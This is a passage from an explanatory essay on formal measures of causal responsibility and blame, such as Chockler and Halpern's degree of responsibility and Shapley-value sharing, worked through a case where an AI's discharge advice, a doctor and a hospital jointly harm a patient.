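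For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch their votes before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, it is 1/501.

When Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. Suzy gets 1/2 because one change, Billy not throwing, would have made her throw decisive. But in the model with variables for the hits, we can hold Billy's miss at its actual value without counting it as a change, which makes Suzy's throw decisive and raises her score to 1. This requires imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Suzy's score returns to 1/2 only if we add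 a restriction that rules this out as unreasonable.

The best argument for the measure is that it grades causes that the but-for test misses. The two snipers score 1/2 each, while under the but-for test neither is a cause. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which three factories pollute at the same time and, under an all-or-nothing test, none of them is ever responsible for the harm. The measure also needs no probabilities about the past, only counting once we have settled the equations and the facts. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) adds some support from psychology by citing experiments in which people allocated responsibility in a broadly similar way.

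### Blame as expected responsibility

Parties rarely know all the facts when they act. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations a party considers possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have responsibility 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets were wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

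The result depends on which probabilities we use: what the party believed, what it should have believed, or what it believes after the event. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these as relevant. In one of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has caught a cold, we can rule out the 70% chance that he would stay well. There is then a 2/3 probability that he would have caught it without the spraying and a 1/3 probability that the spraying made the difference. Joe's blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

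This kind of blame takes no account of what the alternatives would have cost, which Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner later added.

### Scores in the discharge case

Suppose the doctor discharges the patient only because the AI recommends it, and the check that was skipped would have caught the mistake. The advice, the discharge and the skipped check are then all but-for causes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure doesn't divide responsibility among the causes in a chain of any length.

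These scores are still useful to an engineer. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a score of 1 is critical, so a fault-tolerant system should have no such components. Three scores of 1 show that the hospital had no working backup at any stage, but they do not show a court how to divide the damages. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They also concede that a voter in a 100–99 election may feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1–0 election, though both score 1.

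They also suggest giving some variables more weight than others. An act's score is then its weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weight of the changes needed to make it decisive. Weights cannot help with a chain, because a but-for cause needs no changes and scores 1 whatever it weighs. The same problem arises in their own example, in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. The paper scores each person 1/2 and uses weights to separate them. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by the paper's definition both people score 1, with or without weights.

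The measure does better when the AI and the doctor make the same mistake independently. As before, D = A ∨ B, where A is the AI's recommendation to discharge and B is the doctor's own misreading of the file. Each would be decisive if the other were absent, so each scores 1/2. Weights can change the scores here. If we give the doctor's reading three times the weight of the advice, the reading scores 3/4 and the advice 1/4. The discharge order still scores 1, because the patient would have stayed if the doctor had not signed it.

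A party's score therefore falls when somebody else makes the same mistake. If the hospital installs a second AI that also wrongly recommends discharge, and any one of the three errors is enough to cause the harm, each error scores 1/3. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often rejects this reasoning. Under a standard principle of that law, another wrongdoer's part in causing an injury does not reduce a defendant's responsibility.

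After the harm, we usually don't know which type of doctor made the decision, so we average the scores across the types. With probability 7/9, the advice was a but-for cause and scores 1. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, it scores 0 if the doctor never looked at it, 1/2 if he would have acted on either the advice or his own view, and 1 if it stopped him from reading the file. Its average score is therefore 7/9, 8/9 or 1, respectively. The discharge scores 1 in every case, and the skipped check averages 1/2.

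Blame judged before the event gives different figures. For someone who knew that the patient was ill, that nobody would run the check and how often doctors follow advice, the blame for recommending discharge is 0.7. This is the share of doctors whose decision the recommendation would change, assuming that a doctor who always discharges ignores the advice. The doctor did not know that the patient was ill. If he knew that there would be no check, his blame is the probability he gave to her being ill, perhaps 0.05. If the file should have led him to put that probability at 0.6, a lawyer can argue that his blame is 0.6.

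### How the choice of variables changes the scores

The scores, like the verdicts on causation, depend on what we include in the model. The table shows how the scores for two independent mistakes change when we describe the case in different ways.

| Model | AI's advice | Doctor's own reading | Discharge order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable each for advice, reading and order | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
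| Order merged with the harm | 1/2 | 1/2 | no score |
| Advice split into a recommendation and a risk score, either enough for discharge | 1/3 for each part | 1/3 | 1 |
| Variable added for "discharged on the AI's advice alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variable added for "discharged on the doctor's reading alone" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Merging the order with the harm leaves the doctor with no score above 1/2, and splitting the AI's output lowers the score for his reading of the file, although his conduct is the same in both cases. In the last two rows, the variables that the rival lawyers would add move the whole score from one party's mistake to the other's.

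The hospital's score also depends on how we model the check. If we treat whether the check would have worked as an ordinary variable instead of as part of the context, skipping a check that would have failed is one change away from being decisive. It then scores 1/2 instead of 0, which raises the hospital's average after the harm from 1/2 to 3/4.

According to *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable to a causal model can turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more variables cannot turn it back. Two lawyers therefore couldn't keep reversing the verdict forever by adding variables. This result doesn't determine which variables belonged in the model to begin with.

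### Teams, sequences and strategies

The original measure scores individual acts, but a party may have done several things. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) extends the measure to people who share out tasks and fail to reach a goal. The paper uses Halpern's modified definition of a cause and gives each event in a cause a score of 1/k, where k is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. A party that controls m of those events scores m/k, taking whichever cause gives it the highest score.

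Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road project. One contractor has to prepare the site and later surface the road, and a second has to lay cables in between. None of the work gets done. If the cable layer was willing to work, the first contractor's two failures are the whole cause, and the cable layer's degree of responsibility is 0. If the cable layer was also unwilling, there are three failures, so his degree of responsibility is 1/3 and the first contractor's is 2/3. Nobody can observe whether the cable layer was willing, because he never had the chance to start. They suggest presuming that he was unless there is evidence against him, which makes his blame 0.

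Under this rule, the doctor scores 1 even when he and the AI erred independently, because he controls the discharge order, which is a cause by itself. The AI scores 1/2, but its score still depends on how we describe its output. If we split the output into a recommendation and a risk score, the AI controls two of the three events in the joint cause and scores 2/3.

Counting the variables held fixed gives Suzy a score of 1/2 without any special restriction, because her throw and Billy's miss make two. But it also lets a party lower its score by planning more wrongdoing. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. To show that the first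 poisoning was a cause, we have to hold fixed the fact that he did nothing the second time, so he scores 1/2. Without the backup plan he would have scored 1. Similarly, an AI that would have repeated its wrong recommendation in the evening would score lower than one that would have made it only in the morning.

Triantafyllou and colleagues study decisions made in sequence by parties who each see only part of the situation. They change the measure in three ways:

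- A party's own actions no longer count toward k when they serve only as background conditions. The assassin scores 1 with or without a backup plan.
- The score is a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, because a party that could have prevented the outcome in several ways had more power over it.
- An action can be part of a cause only if the party would have had the same information when taking it in the imagined alternative. The cause and its background conditions together must also contain nothing unnecessary.

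The last change deals with cases in which one party reacts to another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. Under the 2022 definition, only the assassin's action is a cause.

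The researchers tested these ideas on a card game between two teams of two. When they corrected the older definitions to meet the new requirements, the players' scores changed by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. The choice of weights also affected the results. In one game, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the method used more information about the same set of causes. The method also assumes that we know each party's decision rule and every relevant chance event, but a hospital's records would not include all of this information.

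Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, prove that, under the modified definition, a group's choices cause an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. In their example, an obstacle detector warns a driving assistant, which brakes while the human driver is distracted. The warning and the braking are both but-for causes of the car not crashing, so each would score 1, just as the advice and the discharge do. Thinking in terms of strategies therefore doesn't divide responsibility along a chain either.

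*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces counting with probabilities. In one example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, to assign responsibility of 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The first car scores higher because its braking was more likely to work.

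### How hard the scores are to compute

Finding a score means searching through combinations of changes, and each extra variable can double the number of combinations. Under the 2001 definition, even deciding whether an event is a cause is *NP-complete* when every variable has two values. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as models grow. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that the 2005 definition puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. For team plans, Alechina and colleagues found a fast way to identify a cause of failure. Computing the scores is still NP-complete in general, but it is fast if there is only one way to make each task possible. These limits matter for long records of many AI systems acting together, but not for the discharge case, which has a handful of variables.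 Triantafyllou and colleagues used exhaustive search for their small card game, and they note that more demanding settings will need methods that scale better.

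## Blame as what each party could expect its choice to do

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) compares probabilities instead of counting changes as Chockler and Halpern did. In its account, a party is to blame for a harm to the extent that it should have expected its choice to make the harm more likely, but it is less to blame if a safer choice would have been burdensome.

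### The degree of blameworthiness

The calculation uses the party's *epistemic state*, which includes the probabilities it gives, before acting, to the ways things might stand. Let a be the act it chose and a′ an alternative. The expected rise in the probability of harm is

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′))

If the alternative was no safer, δ is 0.

This cannot be the whole of blame. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a cost factor:

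(N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative would have cost no more than the act. N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If Bob's death counts as a cost of 99, his blameworthiness is 0.01 when N is 100 and 0.9 when N is 990. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation.

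The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest value of this product across all the alternatives. A party therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to an option that was just as dangerous. If the safest option was very burdensome, a less burdensome but slightly less safe one may determine the degree.

Blameworthiness is always for a particular outcome. In one of the paper's examples, six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the others.

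### Actual and reasonable beliefs

As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the result depends on whose probabilities we use. A drunk driver may believe that he is safe to drive. A doctor may believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warning. Both are nearly blameless if we use their own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities that the doctor would have had if he had read the warning.

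Philosophers disagree about how much awareness blame requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, proposed requirements range from knowing that one's conduct is wrong to merely being able to notice what makes it wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples support the weaker requirement, at least when a party is to blame for its own ignorance. But they concede that people will be far from agreeing on what a reasonable person would have believed.

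Judging people by what it was reasonable to believe can also be too lenient. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that a patient is ill, but her doctor, on a hunch, believes the chance is 50% and discharges her anyway. Using the 5% figure would assign him a tenth of the blame that his own belief implies.

### The discharge case without costs

Suppose that, once the AI has recommended discharge, all three parties reasonably believe there is a 5% chance that the patient is ill. They also know how often doctors follow the advice and that nobody will run the second check. Discharge doesn't harm a healthy patient, so each party is 5% as blameworthy as it would be if all three knew the patient was ill.

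| Choice | Best alternative | Blameworthiness with the illness known | Blameworthiness with a 5% chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor discharges | Admit | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.05 |
| AI recommends discharge | Recommend admission | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.035 |
| Hospital skips the check | Run the check | 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.0225 |

The doctor's figure is the highest because his choice alone determines whether an ill patient goes home. When the illness is known, the AI's figure is 0.7, the same as under Chockler and Halpern's measure. The definition compares the AI's recommendation with the best alternative; comparing it with silence would give only 0.3.

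The figures for a known illness are a judgment in hindsight unless a party knew of the illness or should have known. Parties may also differ in what they should have known. If the hospital had wrongly told the doctor that it would run the check, his blameworthiness would halve to 0.025, since he could have expected the check to catch half his mistakes.

The hospital's blameworthiness of 0.0225 looks small partly because it covers harm to only one patient, while the hospital's rule applies to many. Among 1,000 patients like this one, skipping the check would raise the expected number of harms from 22.5 to 45.

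Reasonable trust in good advice lowers the doctor's blame. Suppose the file alone suggests a 20% chance of illness, and the AI recommends discharge for 20% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients with such files, the AI clears 4 of the 20 who are ill and 76 of the 80 who are healthy, so 4 of the 80 patients it clears, or 5%, are ill. A doctor who discharged a cleared patient would have a blameworthiness of 0.05 if they reasonably trusted the advice, compared with 0.2 if they gave it no weight.

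The difference of 0.15 is not added to anyone else's figure. The AI's is still 0.035 and the hospital's 0.0225, because neither depends on how this doctor arrived at his estimate. If every doctor followed the AI, its figure would rise only to 0.05. This seems right as a judgment of conduct, since a doctor who relies on a good test has done nothing wrong when it fails. It also means that every party can have very little blame for a serious harm, which some people would call a responsibility gap.

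### Raising the risk and causing the harm

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold a party responsible if it chose freely, its conduct was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and it had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being a cause. They define the *avoidance potential* of a choice as the number of plausible combinations of the other parties' actions under which that choice would not be a cause of the outcome. A party had a reasonable opportunity if some acceptable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the choice it made. Beckers restates this last condition with probabilities, so that a party meets it if it failed to minimize its chance of causing the harm.

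For Braham and van Hees, the burden of taking an alternative either rules that alternative out or doesn't matter. A driver who hands his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life by refusing.

Braham and van Hees's condition usually leads to the same judgment as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, because the best way to avoid causing a harm is often to make it less likely. The judgments differ when two snipers shoot the same person, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither can change the probability of the death, so each has a blameworthiness of 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. But each could have avoided being a cause by not firing, so Braham and van Hees hold both responsible.

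Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a similar result with an election. Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. They think it reasonable that Jones would have no blame for Smith's taking power if the army were certain to succeed. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice Jones would have a little blame. That reply doesn't help much with the snipers, because a sniper who is 99% certain that his partner would succeed would have a blameworthiness of only 0.01.

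Beckers argues that minimizing the chance of causing a harm cannot be the main test either. In his example, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. The bomb explodes if any of three detonators works:

- Detonator 1 works if only the first switch is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only the second switch is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever the first switch is on.

The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on his switch. The second assassin turns on his own switch, which guarantees an explosion. The first assassin does nothing, and detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

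The second assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, so his blameworthiness is 0.4. Yet he also minimized his chance of causing it. With his switch on, he causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If the first switch is on, detonator 3 sets off the bomb without him. With his switch off, he causes the explosion if the first switch is on, which has a probability of 0.6, because leaving his switch off lets detonator 1 work alongside detonator 3. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, he is therefore not responsible for the explosion, even though he deliberately made it certain.

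Beckers combines the two conditions and gives priority to the probability of harm. In his definition, a party is responsible if its act was a counterfactual NESS cause of the harm and it believed that some alternative was better in either of these ways:

- The alternative made the harm less likely.
- The alternative left the harm equally likely but made the party less likely to cause it.

Both the bomber and the certain snipers are now responsible. Beckers also turns the definition into a degree:

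degree = rise in the probability of harm + α × rise in the probability of causing it

The formula compares the party's choice with the alternative that makes the harm least likely. If several alternatives tie, it uses the one that makes the party least likely to cause the harm. The number α sets how much causing the harm matters in itself, and the formula does not count a fall in the probability of causing it. The bomber's degree of blame is 0.4, and each certain sniper's is α.

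In the discharge case, each party's chance of causing the harm rises by as much as the harm's probability, assuming that doctors who always discharge ignore the advice. Beckers's formula therefore multiplies all three figures by 1 + α, which leaves their order unchanged. The formula makes more difference when the AI confirms a mistake the doctor has already made. If the AI knows that the patient is ill and that the doctor will discharge her whatever it recommends, but recommends discharge anyway, its blameworthiness is 0. If the doctor would have acted on either his own view or the advice, the advice is also a cause, and the AI's degree under Beckers's formula is α.

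Beckers's degree also depends on what happened, since it is 0 for advice that the doctor ignored. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figure would be the same even if the patient had not been harmed. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the actor's state of mind, but also considered the result when deciding on punishment.

Beckers finds some support for his formula in a study by Kirfel and Lagnado. When either of two people's acts was enough for an outcome, participants assigned more responsibility to a person who acted typically than to one who acted out of character. When the outcome needed both acts, the pattern reversed. The formula gives the same results. For example, if one bullet is enough to kill, a reliable assassin with a hesitant partner can expect his own shot to make most of the difference.

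### The hundred fishermen

Judging blame by what each party could expect its choice to do is known to fail when many parties act at once. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each believes that at least 10 others will very probably overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. They all overfish, and the fish die out.

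One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. Suppose each fisherman thinks that every other has an independent 20% chance of overfishing, so he expects about 20 others to overfish. The probability that exactly nine do is then about 0.0017, and this is his blameworthiness. The blameworthiness of all 100 fishermen adds up to only 0.17, although together they destroyed the lake. If they expect more overfishing, both figures are lower.

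Substituting reasonable beliefs does not help, because the fishermen's beliefs were already reasonable. Each correctly predicted that the others would overfish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the result "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest judging the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1.

The same problem can arise with only two parties. Suppose an ill patient goes home if either the AI or the doctor clears her, and each is 95% certain that the other will. If both clear her knowing she is ill, each still has a blameworthiness of only 0.05.

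Braham and van Hees avoid this result. They consider herders who ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many animals. Each herder could have avoided being a cause by grazing fewer. All of them are therefore responsible, provided that it was reasonable to demand this of them and that each herd belonged to some group of herds just large enough to ruin the pasture. The same reasoning covers the fishermen. But this account only classifies each person as responsible or not. Beckers's formula gives degrees of responsibility, and each fisherman's degree is close to α, a number whose value Beckers leaves open.

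Braham and van Hees's condition can also leave nobody responsible. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* describes two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to a station and the other to a café. Neither could have made missing each other less likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it. That seems acceptable for a missed meeting, but a patient harmed by a similar lack of coordination might expect someone to be held responsible. We could ask whether the parties should have agreed on a plan earlier, but the model would have to include that earlier choice.

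### What the parties intended

Blameworthiness does not depend on what a party was trying to do. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it toward one man. Leaving costs aside, a person who pulls the lever to save the five has a blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might prefer to call that person responsible but not blameworthy.

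They define *intention* separately. Roughly, a party acts in order to affect something if some other act would have been at least as good from its point of view had that thing been settled regardless of what it did. Someone who pulls the lever intends to save the five people, because there would be no reason to pull it if they were safe anyway, but does not intend the one man's death, because there would still be a reason to pull it if he were going to die anyway.

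The intended result is the one the party most wanted among those it thought possible. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, even though the operation caused it.

What someone intended can depend on which alternatives we consider. For example, a man saves one person when he could have saved two by ruining his new shoes. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to save a life, but if we also compare it with saving two, he intended to protect his shoes as well. Similarly, if a hospital bought a cheap AI, whether it intended to save money may depend on whether we consider the better system it could have bought.

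In the discharge case, none of the parties intended the harm. The doctor wanted to send a healthy patient home, and the hospital wanted to save staff time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not combine intention and blameworthiness into a single score, because they think it is unclear how to do so. Intention therefore does not change the three figures. It is a separate finding, which would matter if, for example, a vendor had designed its AI to empty beds regardless of the risk.

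### What an AI can be said to expect

To apply these definitions to an AI, we need to say what counts as its choices and beliefs. Beckers treats anything an AI does when its program runs correctly as under its control. Its beliefs are harder to define. On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had models decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, among other tasks. For each patient, they asked a model 16 questions, including requests for a probability, decisions about testing and bets. They then checked whether a single number, treated as the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease, could predict its other answers. This number predicted the answers of highly capable models well, but weaker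 models were much less consistent. With the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers.

This supports using an AI's stated probability of illness in the calculation, at least for capable models. But a model may not have one fixed belief about a patient. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A hospital would need a record of the run that produced the advice, because asking the AI again might give a different probability.

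An AI's stated reasons are less reliable evidence. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models such as GPT-5-mini choose between pairs of options, including drugs that differed in safety and effectiveness. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. The factor the AI named as most important matched the statistical model's only about 61% of the time.

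Researchers have also tested for intention in AI systems. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives the example of a user who tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack and is told to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice once he says an ambulance is on its way, it intended him to call one. A hospital could similarly tell its AI that plenty of beds are free and see whether it still recommends discharge. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which developed the underlying definition of intention, cautions that the definition assumes a system acts on a causal model of its surroundings, and that it is unclear how far language models do so.

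Even a clearly measured belief may be a bad basis for assigning blame. If the AI was certain that the patient was healthy, its own beliefs would give it a blameworthiness of 0, just as the drunk driver's would. We would need to know what the AI should have believed, and the obvious evidence is what its developer knew about its errors.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) offers a legal precedent for this. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had reversed trades that computer programs made automatically, and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. The court had to decide whose knowledge of the mistake mattered. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the majority looked to what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. Fountain Court Chambers' *major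 judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by singapore court of appeal* (2020) adds that the majority also considered what the programmer should have known. The ruling concerned contracts and *deterministic* programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. The developer of a medical AI usually knows its error rates but cannot foresee its advice to a particular patient.

The developer also chose to release the system. Suppose that the earlier error rates apply, 20% of patients are ill, and doctors respond to every ill patient as in the discharge case, with no second check. Without the AI, the probability that a patient comes to harm is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With the AI, a fifth of ill patients get wrong advice and the rest correct advice, so the probability is 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.068. Releasing the AI lowered the probability of harm, so the developer's blameworthiness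 compared with not releasing it is 0. If the developer could have released a version that made half as many of these errors at no extra cost, the probability of harm would have been 0.054, and the developer's blameworthiness compared with releasing that version would be 0.068 − 0.054 = 0.014.

Neither figure can replace the 0.035 for the AI's recommendation. We can use the developer's test results to work out what probability of illness the AI should have assigned this patient. But if we blamed the developer only for releasing the system, an AI that helps patients on average could give one of them dangerous advice, and no blame would attach to that advice.

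## Blame as a share of a joint failure

A hundred fishermen who together destroy a lake can each be almost blameless when judged individually, because none of them expected to make a difference alone. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore work out how blameworthy the group is as a whole and then divide that blame among its members. The shares add up to the group's total, which suits a court that has to divide damages. However, this method can assign a careful party more blame than a careless one.

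### The blame of a group

A group's blameworthiness, like an individual's, is the reduction in the probability of harm that it could have achieved, discounted for cost. For a group, the cost includes the effort of coordinating. The fishermen might have had to lobby for a legal limit on catches or install sensors to monitor them. Friedenberg and Halpern think it may be impossible to model such efforts in full, so they attach a cost to each pattern of behavior the group could have brought about. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so difficult that the group's blame is close to 0. If a low-cost system of fines would have saved the fish, the group's blame is close to 1, and each fisherman's equal share is about 0.01, roughly six times his individual blameworthiness of 0.0017.

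Their main example is a committee of seven that rejects a good bill. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote no. Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that pressure from all seven would have raised this to 95%. That pressure would have raised the bill's chance of passing by about 0.453. Discounting this for cost gives a group blame of about 0.390.

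Member 1's share is about 0.073. Member 2 had the same beliefs, but her share is about 0.120 because changing her vote would have cost her 500, compared with 2,000 for member 1. The group's blame is 0.390 whichever member's figures are used, because its best alternative was for everyone to apply pressure without that member changing her vote. In some smaller groups, the best alternative did include changing her vote, so the lower cost raises member 2's share. Even a member who voted yes has a share of about 0.022, since she could have helped to persuade the others.

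### From group blame to individual shares

Friedenberg and Halpern require three things of any rule for dividing the group's blame:

- *Efficiency*: the individual shares add up to the group's blame.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the parties doesn't change their shares.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if a party adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

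In 1985 Young proved that only one rule meets all three requirements. This is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To apply it to blame, imagine that the parties correct their conduct one at a time. Each party's contribution is the further reduction in harm when its turn comes. This depends on who has already gone, so the Shapley value averages the contribution over every possible order. As a formula, party i's share is

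Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, v(S) is the blame of group S, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The sum covers every group that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Efficiency is open to dispute, since some philosophers deny that a group's blame can always be divided. But the Shapley value has an advantage over Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes needed, not on how many such sets exist. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) describes how a measure of this kind can rank one part of a system above another because the first has a single set of three changes,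 even though the second has hundreds of sets of four, while the Shapley value ranks the second part higher.

### The shares in the discharge case

In the discharge case, acting rightly means the AI recommends admission, the hospital runs the check and the doctor admits the patient. If we leave costs aside and treat the illness as known, the reductions in harm are as follows.

| Parties that act rightly | Probability of harm | Reduction |
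|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hospital | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AI | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| AI and hospital | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Doctor, alone or with others | 0 | 0.9 |

The doctor's reduction is 0.9, rather than 1 as in his individual blameworthiness, because the calculation allows for the 10% of doctors who would never have discharged this patient. Three parties have six possible orders.

| Order in which the parties correct their conduct | AI | Hospital | Doctor |
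|---|---|---|---|
| AI, hospital, doctor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AI, doctor, hospital | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hospital, AI, doctor | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Hospital, doctor, AI | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Doctor, AI, hospital | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Doctor, hospital, AI | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| *Total* | *1.75* | *1.00* | *2.65* |
| *Average (total ÷ 6)* | *0.292* | *0.167* | *0.442* |
| *Share of the blame* | *32%* | *19%* | *49%* |

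For example, when the hospital goes first, it lowers the probability of harm by 0.45. If the AI goes next, the total reduction rises to 0.8, so the AI adds 0.35. The doctor then adds the last 0.1. Before rounding, the three averages add up to 0.9.

The percentages would be the same if the parties had thought the patient had only a 5% chance of being ill, because every figure in the table would shrink by the same factor. They also stay the same once we know that the harm occurred, because that divides every figure by 0.9.

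| Situation, given the harm | Probability | AI | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice would have changed the doctor's decision, and the check would have worked | 7/18 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Correct advice would have changed his decision, but the check would have failed | 7/18 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| He would have discharged her anyway, but the check would have worked | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
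| He would have discharged her anyway, and the check would have failed | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Average* | | *32%* | *19%* | *49%* |

In each row, the Shapley value divides the blame equally among the parties who could each have prevented the harm alone, while the degree of responsibility gives each of them a score of 1. The gap between the doctor's share and the AI's comes entirely from the 2/9 probability that the doctor would have ignored correct advice. If every doctor followed correct advice, the two shares would be equal, even though the doctor makes the final decision.

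The Shapley value also does not distinguish a harm that any one party could have prevented from a harm that no party could have prevented alone. Two snipers who fire at the same victim each get half the blame, because both had to hold their fire to save him. An AI and a doctor also get half each when either could have saved the patient alone.

### Other rules for dividing blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Shapley value with several other rules. *Marginal contribution* bases each party's blame on the improvement it could have made while everyone else carried on as before. The *Banzhaf index*, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a party's contributions over all the groups it could join, giving each group equal weight. The researchers also proposed *average participation*. For each possible group, this rule gives the members equal shares of the harm the group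 could have prevented, leaving out any party that never makes a difference. It then averages the results over all the groups.

In the discharge case, the AI belongs to four of the seven possible groups, so its figure under average participation is (0.7 + 0.8/2 + 0.9/2 + 0.9/3) / 7 = 0.264.

| Rule | AI | Hospital | Doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.05 |
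| Shapley value | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.442 | 0.9 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.263 | 0.138 | 0.413 | 0.813 |
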